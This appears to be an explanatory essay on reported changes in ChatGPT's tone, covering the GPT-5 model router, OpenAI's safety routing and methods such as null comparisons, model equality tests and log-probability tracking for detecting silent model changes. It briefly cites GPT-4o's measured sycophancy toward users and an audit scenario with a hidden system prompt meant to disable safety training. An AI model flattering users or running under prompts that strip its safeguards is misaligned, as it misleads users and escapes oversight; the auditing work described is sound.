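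| Emotional messages, as a share of all messages | Warm replies overall, after the change | Warm replies to emotional messages |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 74% | 50% |
| 1% | 78.7% | 50% |
| 0.03% | 78.99% | 50% |

The last row uses a real figure from OpenAI, which estimates that 0.03 percent of conversations and 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, as heise online's *ChatGPT* reports. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A company that tracked only average warmth could make the chatbot much colder toward all of them without seeing the average change.

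The same arithmetic explains why users disagree about whether the chatbot changed. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes sees no change, someone who confides in it every evening sees a large change, and someone who does both equally often gets warm replies about 65 percent of the time. The recipe user may test the complaint with a few neutral questions, get the usual friendly answers, and conclude that the other person is imagining the change.

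### The GPT-5 launch

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's menu of models with GPT-5, which it described as a single auto-switching system. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, but GPT-4o and the other older models disappeared. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. Existing chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, so a person returning to a months-long conversation could find a different model continuing it.

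Complaints came almost immediately, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds. Some people had lost a tool they relied on for work, or suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed the old model's personality. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. That is a lot of upvotes for Reddit, which shows that some people cared strongly, but it is very few for a product with 700 million weekly users, so we can't infer from it how many noticed a difference.

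Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 8 August with a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken and been out of action for part of the previous day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He said OpenAI was also adjusting the point at which the router switched between models, and would make it clearer which model was answering. Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

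On 12 August OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users and added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Three days later it made GPT-5's default personality warmer, because users had found it "too reserved and professional". The model would now add small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It didn't say whether it had changed the weights or the system prompt.

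### Which complaints fit the router?

The router got the blame in the headline of Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). It can explain some of the complaints well and others hardly at all:

| Complaint | Most plausible cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 seemed stupid on launch day | The broken switcher |
| Hard questions got quick, shallow answers later on | The router misjudging difficulty |
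| Answers got worse after a lot of use | A usage limit and a mini model |
| Replies were reserved all week | The new models |
| A favourite model was gone | OpenAI's decision to remove it |

*The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports that the router kept sending prompts to less capable variants unless users added phrases like "think harder". This fault mostly affected the chatbot's competence, and the article treats the shorter replies that people disliked as a separate problem.

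The timing also makes the router less likely to be the main cause of the coldness. The router was broken for part of one day, but OpenAI was still responding to complaints about GPT-5's manner a week later. Even a working router couldn't have sent anyone to GPT-4o, which was no longer one of its options.

OpenAI's test results also suggest that whichever GPT-5 model the router picked, people who had enjoyed GPT-4o's praise would get much less of it. For GPT-5, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in post-training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. The drop from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is nearly eight times the gap between the two GPT-5 models. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and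 75 percent less common among paying users.

OpenAI's decision to make the default personality warmer suggests that GPT-5 had lost some warmth along with some sycophancy, although a model could lose one and keep the other.

The router could still have made ChatGPT's manner uneven. If the fast model and the reasoning model differ in tone, the chatbot's tone will shift as a conversation moves between easy and hard questions. OpenAI seems to have thought they differed, because a year later it set out to make them sound more alike.

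### Safety routing in September 2025

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations to reasoning models when a user showed signs of "acute distress". On 27 September users found that the app was switching models, often in conversations they considered harmless. The next day Nick Turley said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics", which worked much like the existing routing for hard questions. The Decoder pointed out that this description was broader than the one in the original announcement.

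The router chose a model for each message, so the chatbot's manner could change within one conversation. If each emotional message has a 60 percent chance of going to model B, the chance that the same model answers five in a row is only 9 percent (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). This assumes independent decisions, and a real router probably makes similar decisions about similar messages. Still, a user could confide in one model, get a careful reply from another and then return to the first, with no change in the name at the top of the screen.

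Paying customers were angry. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield compared their experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that the switches between models changed the tone and intensity of creative and emotional conversations.

On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. It had just trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress, and said the model now handled such questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking, which is slower. A GPT-4o user who wrote something sad in October might therefore have received a reply from a different model that had also just been updated.

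OpenAI also added a notice, "Used GPT-5", to replies when the router had switched models. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum thread begun by Diana (2025), quotes the company's help page, which calls the notice the "source of truth" about which model answered. The page warns that a model's own statement about its identity is generated text and may be wrong. Turley had told users that ChatGPT would name the active model if they asked, so anyone who followed his advice may have got a false answer. One person in the thread said the desktop version showed the information only when the user hovered over a small icon, and the mobile app didn't show it at all.

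Diana complained that GPT-4o's fiction had become emotionally flat around 9 October. Using her own criteria, she scored it 14 out of 14 before the change and 4 out of 14 after. Others in the thread suspected that ChatGPT was silently switching users to GPT-5. That is possible, but Diana said API users had noticed the same flattening, and ChatGPT's router doesn't handle API requests. If she was right about the API, the router can't be the whole cause.

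### Forty-eight messages

Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025) is the most detailed outside investigation of the safety router. It covers 48 exchanges between ChatGPT and one user, who called the chatbot "Nexus". In the rerouted exchanges, the replies' metadata listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI hadn't announced, and showed that the automatic switcher was on.

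This is strong evidence that a switch took place. The name came from ChatGPT's own data rather than the model's description of itself, other users found the same thing, and Turley confirmed the general mechanism. The Decoder mentions a second name users found, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", apparently for requests that might be illegal. The names don't show what the models were, though. "gpt-5-chat-safety" could have had its own weights or been an existing GPT-5 model with a different system prompt.

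Lex also tried to work out what triggered the switch. The best evidence is a pair of similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the normal model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. The requests ask for the same task and differ mainly in affection, so Lex concluded that the router reacts to affectionate framing.

It might, but a single pair is weak evidence. If the router had moved half of this user's messages regardless of wording, a pair would still come out this way one time in four (0.5 × 0.5). Ten pairs with the same result would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance about once in a million tries. The second request also contains both praise and a pet name, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show which one mattered. And because both requests refer to an earlier reply, a router that uses the type of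 conversation could have reacted to that reply, or to something the user wrote ten minutes before.

The rest of the analysis has a selection problem. Lex picked out the exchanges that had gone to the safety model, then classified the user's messages in them using another language model, DeepSeek V3.1. Many were personal, such as "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." But someone who has named the chatbot probably writes a lot of personal messages. If 80 percent of all the messages were personal, about 80 percent of the rerouted ones would be too, even if the router had chosen them at random. Finding the trigger requires comparing how often personal and impersonal messages were rerouted.

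Lex nevertheless called the evidence "irrefutable", claimed that any emotional or persona-based prompt triggers the router, and suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection law. The data can't establish that every such prompt triggers it, and they come from one account during what OpenAI called a test. The analysis also doesn't measure whether the safety model's replies were colder.

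Another possible explanation is that the harmless messages were rerouted by mistake. Acute distress is rare, so even a detector designed to flag only distress could have rerouted many affectionate remarks, just as most of the requests a safety classifier flags can be harmless.

Lex's complaint about disclosure is better supported. Users who had selected GPT-4o had reason to expect replies from that model. OpenAI had announced that it would route some conversations, but it hadn't told users when it was routing theirs, and its two descriptions of the trigger didn't match.

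### Safety or savings?

Several people in Diana's thread thought safety was a pretext for saving OpenAI money. One claimed to have screenshots of rerouted messages with nothing sensitive in them. Another pointed out that OpenAI's API prices were lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. A third replied that prices reflect competition as well as costs, and that Google charged the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A better argument against the savings theory is that OpenAI first sent the sensitive messages to reasoning models, which write a lot of hidden text before answering and so tend to be expensive to run. A company that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to do that. The move to GPT-5 Instant in October probably did make the safety routing cheaper, and OpenAI could have been motivated by both safety and cost.

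### What happened to ChatGPT's router

OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the automatic switching for difficulty:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go (the cheapest paid plan) lose automatic switching to reasoning |
| 17 March 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an optional setting on other plans |
| 6 August 2026 | An updated GPT-5.6 Sol gives both quick and long answers on Plus and Pro |
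| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro lose automatic switching to reasoning |

OpenAI said it made the December change to "maximize choice." Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking. The title of Gizmodo's article, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months, which reduced the number of daily users because people preferred fast answers to better ones.

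Those percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the router changed ChatGPT's average tone. Even if the reasoning model was colder than the fast one by as much as B is colder than A, a rise of about 6 points in its share would have lowered the share of warm replies by only about 3 points. The actual difference in warmth between the two models is unknown and may have been much smaller. So the average free user probably wouldn't have noticed a change in tone when the router was removed, though people who asked a lot of hard questions might have.

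GPT-4o, the model that many of the rerouted users had wanted, left ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026.

The August update addressed the difference between the voices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that Sol replaced the separate models behind the Instant and Thinking modes. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that moving to a higher effort should feel like the model taking more time, "not like you're switching to a different model with its own tone or style". If that worked, switching between quick and slow answers should now change the chatbot's apparent personality much less than it did in 2025.

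Since September, a Plus or Pro user who selects Instant stays on Instant, however hard the question is. OpenAI says that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level, although the original router used such requests as one of its inputs. Business and enterprise accounts have their own rules.

OpenAI said in September that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, but it didn't say how often this happens or which topics now trigger it. If a Plus or Pro user on Instant finds that the chatbot turns careful in one sad conversation, a different model may have written those replies. If the same user finds it colder about everything, routing by difficulty is no longer a good explanation.

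ChatGPT may also automatically switch people who exceed their allowance to a fallback model that doesn't appear in the menu. When OpenAI replaced one such model in July 2026, it said the new one was better at calibrating its tone. Since April, ChatGPT has also offered "Fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a reliable answer ready. These ignore the user's memory and past chats, so they may seem less personal than the chatbot's usual replies.

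Users continue to report switches that OpenAI hasn't explained. In the forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user says that from 29 April 2026 all their conversations, on every device, went to GPT-5.4 Thinking although they had chosen GPT-5.5. Support staff passed the case to specialists. In another thread, *Issue*, a user describes a debug panel that listed a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking and a response from GPT-5.5 mini. As with Lex's data, the recorded model name is good evidence of a switch, but a usage limit, a fault or an account restriction could have caused it.

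## How to establish that a chatbot's behaviour has changed

Most people who think a chatbot has changed have no recorded model name to point to, only the impression its replies made on them.

### What complaints are worth

An unchanged chatbot will still draw complaints if enough people use it. The chatbot in the earlier example gives a curt reply one time in ten, so three curt replies in a row should happen once in a thousand tries. If a million people each send it three messages one morning, about 1,000 of them will get only curt replies. If one in twenty of those people posts about it on a forum, the forum will have about 50 complaints by lunchtime.

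Memory probably makes this worse. Users compare today's reply with the old replies they remember, and an unusually helpful conversation about a divorce is easier to remember than dozens of routine answers about spreadsheets. An average new reply can then seem like a decline because the user is comparing it with replies that were better than the chatbot's usual ones.

Complaints can also influence one another. Someone who reads that the chatbot has become cold will start noticing cold replies, so a hundred posts in one thread may contain far fewer than a hundred independent observations. When there are few posts, each one can also have a large effect on the results. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to model releases, had only 24 posts about DeepSeek R1 in its shortest pre-release window, so a single post could shift a topic's share by about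 4 percentage points.

But users have sometimes noticed a real change before the company did. Complaints preceded both of Anthropic's postmortems, and OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off about GPT-4o before its flattery became notorious. Users also noticed that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the comparison site Chatbot Arena seemed unlike the one Meta had released to the public, and later measurements confirmed the difference. These cases don't show how often users are right, because companies rarely publish postmortems about baseless complaints.

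How much a wave of complaints should persuade anyone depends on how often such waves occur when nothing is wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a real fault in one week out of 20, and complaints surge in 60 percent of faulty weeks but also in 10 percent of ordinary ones. After a surge, the chance of a real fault is

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24 percent

That is nearly five times the starting chance, and still well short of even odds. Now suppose the complaints are about Thai words in English answers, and that a surge of that kind occurs in only 0.5 percent of ordinary weeks. The same calculation gives 86 percent. (All of these rates are invented.)

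Specific complaints are therefore much more useful than general ones. Someone could say "it feels lobotomised" in almost any week, whether or not the chatbot had changed. One Reddit user, paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking was finishing tasks in ten seconds that normally took a minute, and returning nonsense. Anyone could check that by rerunning an old prompt and timing the response.

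### What the reaction to losing GPT-4o can show

Several studies have examined users' #keep4o hashtag protest against the removal of GPT-4o. These studies are good evidence about the users but much weaker evidence about the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for practical purposes such as work, and nearly half of those also expressed attachment to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted 57,419 posts by theme and found that only 15 percent were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Other posts dealt with trust in OpenAI, how it handled the model's retirement, or the campaign.

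People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post under that hashtag, so neither collection can show how many users noticed a change. The posts also mix different losses, such as the loss of a warm tone and the loss of a familiar model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a user who said the previous model felt like "a friend of my heart" and asked for the choice to return to it. That user would have lost a familiar model even if the replacement had been just as warm.

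*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured the models themselves, because its authors knew of no published study that had tested users' claims that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "robotic". It concluded that empathy was not what had changed. A broader set of personality measurements, discussed below, also complicates the users' account.

### A sound test

A convincing test needs replies from before the change, so the tester has to start collecting them while the chatbot still seems fine. In the simplest version, the tester sends a fixed set of prompts, each in a new chat with memory off, and saves the replies. After the suspected change, the tester sends the same prompts again under the same conditions.

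The prompts should resemble the conversations in which people noticed the problem. Each prompt needs several runs on each version, because a difference between just one reply from each could be due to chance.

Whoever grades the replies shouldn't know which are old and which are new. The tester can remove dates and model names, shuffle the replies and ask for a narrow judgement, such as whether each reply contains a disclaimer. A language model can also do the grading, provided the same version grades both sets. If the tester calls the grader by an alias and the provider updates the model behind it between the two gradings, a change in the grader will look like a change in the chatbot.

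The null comparison, which compares the system with itself, is the step people most often leave out. The tester collects two sets of replies before anything has changed and measures the difference between them. If two sets from the same week differ by 6 percentage points, a difference of 7 points a month later is little evidence that the system has changed.

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), it also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8 and 7.0 percent. The March and June versions were openly different releases, so the study showed how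 much an update could change behaviour, not that OpenAI had secretly altered a fixed version.

### How many replies are enough?

Suppose a chatbot used to add a disclaimer to 30 percent of its replies, and a tester wants to know whether the rate has risen to 40 percent. Two choices determine the number of replies needed. With a 5 percent significance level, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. With 80 percent power, it detects a real rise of this size four times in five. The usual approximation is

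n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n is the number of replies in each set, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. For rates of 30 and 40 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 replies before and 350 after.

Small changes are expensive to detect because the gap between the rates is squared:

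| Rate before | Rate after | Replies needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |
| 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,310 |

Someone who compares 20 old replies with 20 new ones has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in how often a behaviour appears. Finding no difference is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour hasn't changed.

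The formula treats every reply as independent, but replies to the same prompt aren't. Sending one prompt 350 times gives a very precise measure of the chatbot's behaviour on that prompt and almost no information about its behaviour on others. It is better to spread the replies over many prompts and compare the releases on each one, which removes the variation caused by some prompts attracting more disclaimers than others.

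A tester who measures many traits needs a stricter standard for each. With 40 independent traits and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by 40.

Checking every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a way to monitor APIs with a fixed set of prompts, and handles repeated checking with e-values, scores that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. When a suitable sequence of these scores is multiplied together as the data arrive, the product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 if the system is unchanged. The tester can therefore check every day and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

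### Forty traits in three families of models

In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues applied much of this to named releases. They sent 500 English prompts from real Chatbot Arena conversations to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. For each of 40 traits, such as friendliness and verbosity, it chose the reply that showed more of the trait, or answered "both" or "neither".

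They call their measure strength. In this setup it works out as

strength = share of pairs in which the model shows more of the trait − share in which GPT-4o does

If the judge finds the new model friendlier in 42 percent of pairs, GPT-4o friendlier in 18 percent, and no difference in the rest, the strength is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1.

To compare stability, Findeis and colleagues took the largest gap between any two models in a family on each trait, then averaged those gaps over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for three ChatGPT models (the chat versions of GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.3) and 0.13 each for the Claude and Gemini models. The larger ChatGPT figure is more striking because those models were released closer together than the others.

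The average hides what changed, though:

| Trait | Largest gap, ChatGPT | Largest gap, Claude | Largest gap, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Verbosity | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Complimenting the user | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 40 traits | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

About 40 percent of ChatGPT's instability came from four traits related to length and formatting: bold text, structured formatting, verbosity and conciseness. Gemini's friendliness changed more than ChatGPT's, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was far friendlier than its successors. The averages would therefore mislead someone who cared only about warmth.

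The figures for individual models are also relevant to the complaints about GPT-5. On these prompts, the judge rated the chat version of GPT-5 warmer than GPT-4o, the model people missed, with differences of +0.26 for a friendlier tone and +0.15 for empathy. GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-4o on both (−0.18 and −0.09), and GPT-5.3 scored slightly above it on both.

This doesn't refute the people who found GPT-5 cold. The prompts came from general traffic, in which confessions and long friendships with the chatbot are presumably rare. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer a week after its launch, so the tested version may not be the one people first used. But the protest isn't enough evidence that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o in general.

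The choice of judge is another source of doubt. When Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the Gemini models as well, the two judges reached the same verdict (more, less or no significant difference) on 68 percent of the results and found significant differences in opposite directions on only 2.5 percent. A large gap is therefore fairly unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, but a gap of 0.1 could.

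Their measurements of Llama 4 Maverick leave no such doubt. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm against the public one, so it was wordier and more excited in nearly every pair. The researchers didn't need access to the Arena model, because Chatbot Arena had published a set of its replies. They gave the same prompts to the public version. Old replies can therefore serve as a baseline after a model is no longer available, as long as someone kept the prompts.

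### A month of daily questions

Ordinary users can't keep the model version fixed, so a test through the consumer app comes closer to their experience. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) ran such a test from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He asked five chatbot configurations twice a day, in new temporary chats, to judge 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to 5, along with 15 imaginary reforms. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

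| Comparison of scores for the presidential actions | Average difference | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, waiting 25 days changed the answers less than switching to another company's chatbot would have.

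The first row is an imperfect null comparison because both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, while the order changed overnight. Runs a day apart differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the new order. Lengthening the gap from one day to 25 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. A tester who compared the 25-day figure with the same-day one would therefore mistake much of the effect of reordering the list for drift. A null comparison should include every incidental change, such as list order, that the real comparison will include.

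Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that the slow averages would have hidden:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end). On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested.
- Mistral moved his account to a new version of its app on 27 September. Its comments on the presidential actions became nearly three times as long, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
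- On five days shortly before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, both Opus 5 settings became more neutral. Words of doubt such as "uncertain" appeared in about twice as many comments.

For Sonnet, he used a permutation test, which checks how often a random choice of six days would produce a difference as large as the real one. For comment length, fewer than one choice in 10,000 did. The evidence is good because he grouped the days by the reported cutoff, not by the comments.

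The Opus episode is harder to judge because he identified the odd days by their scores, and the five strangest days of any month will differ from the rest. He therefore compared all the days before the Opus 5.5 release with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. This test is fairer, though he chose it after noticing the episode. The cause of the episode remains unknown.

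The study measured political judgements, and its only measures close to tone were comment length and expressions of doubt. It still shows that a chatbot's answers can change for a few days and then change back while the app looks the same. A tester who sampled once in August and once in October would have missed two of the three changes.

### How small a change can a test detect?

A finding of "no change" means little unless the tester says how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan designed a test to address this. It measures disposition, his term for a model's stable tendencies to do things such as refuse dangerous requests, accept being stopped, or decline more power than a task needs. His two models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were small and open, so he could deliberately change them by training them on harmful medical advice.

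For two of the tendencies, he used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and counted all six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. Every model answered the full set twice. Across 40 model versions and settings, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent intervals wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

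The smallest change he could reliably detect was 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the sample-size formula). That was roughly 3 to 11 percentage points for those two tendencies, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, where he had 35 questions without paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. The test would therefore probably miss a 10-point increase in the percentage of harmful requests a chatbot complied with.

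Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The grader contributed between 2 and 16 percent of it, so a tester with a limited budget should usually add questions before improving the grader.

Tests of Qwen also show how a large change can be missed. After training on data in which three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model in its default setting, with reasoning on, gave good answers to the questions on self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. A tester who checked only the default setting would have concluded that the model had not changed, but users who later chose a faster mode without reasoning would have seen different behaviour. In an earlier trial, an overall score across seven tendencies also stayed the same while individual tendencies changed.

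These results are for small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, and for tendencies that matter for safety. Warmth might be noisier or easier to measure, but his method would still work for it. Studies of chatbot personality would be easier to trust if they all reported the smallest change they could detect.

### Tests that look for any change at all

Another group of tests ignores personality and checks only whether an API's output has changed. If P is the old distribution over replies and Q the new one, the tester looks for evidence against

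P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin gave this problem its name in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). Their test collects several replies to each prompt from two APIs, or from one API at two times, and calculates

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. In the formula, y and y′ are replies from the first source, z and z′ are replies from the second, and k measures how similar two replies are, character by character. If the two sources are the same, a reply resembles replies from the other source as much as it resembles others from its own, so the result should be close to zero. The test needs only the text of the replies.

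The rank-based uniformity test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also needs a trusted local copy of the model. It sends each of 100 prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. It then scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are under the local model, and ranks the API's reply among the local replies to the same prompt. If the API runs the same model, a rank of 3 is as likely as a rank of 50 or 97. Ranks that bunch together are evidence of a different model.

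One test takes 100 paid calls and 10,000 locally generated replies. Because the prompts can be ordinary questions, a dishonest provider would find it hard to spot the test and send those questions to the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests when a provider secretly replaced anywhere from none to all of its traffic. The figures below average the chance of detection over all those shares:

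| Secret change | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden system prompt meant to disable safety training | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits each | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The tests allow a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so a detection rate of 0.05 means they detected essentially nothing. Both tests can detect a drastic new system prompt but mostly miss mild compression. Outsiders can't run the rank-based test on ChatGPT's or Claude's main models because those weights are private.

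The most sensitive method reads the probabilities behind the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities wobble a little even when nothing has changed, partly because a request's result depends on what else the server is processing. The method therefore averages about ten requests from each period and computes

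S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens observed. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would make it.

In trials on five open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which means one adjustment of the weights after one training example. It was also extremely cheap:

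| Method | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Accuracy in telling changed models from unchanged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Model equality testing | $146 | 0.670 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.878 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It isn't comparable with the figures in the previous table. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

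Log-probabilities are often unavailable. Only 23 percent of the API endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only output tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable alternatives. It searches for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, since even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. However, the method works at a low temperature, which several of the newest models don't let developers set.

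### From a detected change to a visible one

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to verify the changes. Two of the providers they asked said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

Users may not have noticed any of the 37. A shift in the probability of the first token after "x" doesn't necessarily make a chatbot colder, and one step of fine-tuning almost certainly wouldn't. In one flagged case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text assigned to the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer (the program that converts between text and tokens).

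Zhu and colleagues found an even more trivial difference. The model equality test had a 100 percent detection rate when comparing a Mistral model on one commercial service with the original, but the service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. When the researchers put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21 percent.

A method that reads only the first token of a reply can also miss a real change. If a provider shortened replies by making the model more likely to stop, the first token could stay the same even as users complained of curtness. First-token tracking is most useful for deciding when to run the slower comparison of disclaimers, friendliness or refusals.

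None of these tests identifies the layer responsible. Chauvin and colleagues say they don't try to identify it with theirs, since new weights, a new system prompt and new server software can all alter the probabilities. The personality tests have the same limitation. If disclaimers rise from 30 to 40 percent over 350 well-chosen replies, the chatbot has very probably become more cautious, but an edited prompt, a retrained model or a router that sends more messages to a careful model could each have caused the increase.

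## How to tell which layer changed

To attribute a change to one layer, a tester needs a comparison in which only that layer differs. If W is the average warmth of a large sample of replies, the effect of a new system prompt is

W(new prompt, everything else the same) − W(old prompt, everything else the same)

The same subtraction works for the other layers, but only the developer can run all of these comparisons. Users and outside researchers have to look for situations where some layers happen to stay fixed. For instance, a new chat removes the old conversation, and the API normally leaves out the app's system prompt and router.

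Each layer also has typical symptoms:

| Layer | Scope | Onset | Within one conversation | In the API? | Visible notice | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | All replies, or some servers if it's a fault | Sudden | From the first reply; a fault may come and go | Yes, if the serving code changed | Almost never | Weights |
| Weights | Everyone who gets that model | Sudden, or over days as the release spreads | From the first reply | Yes under an alias, no under an old snapshot | Usually a release note | System prompt |
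| Hidden context | Everyone in the app (system prompt), one user (memory) or some chats (reminders) | Sudden | From the first reply, except for reminders | Normally no | Rarely | Weights |
| Safety classifier | Certain subjects | Sudden | From the flagged message, sometimes to the end | Often | Often for a fallback, never for a hidden safeguard | Caution in the weights |
| Router | Certain kinds of message, or users over a limit | Sudden | Can change with every message | Normally no | Sometimes a label | Weights or a classifier |

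Onset is the least useful column because a company can change any of the five layers on any day. Scope and presence in the API distinguish the layers better, though not perfectly. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 distress update changed the weights but mainly affected emotional conversations, so a user could easily have mistaken it for routing.

### A user's diagnosis

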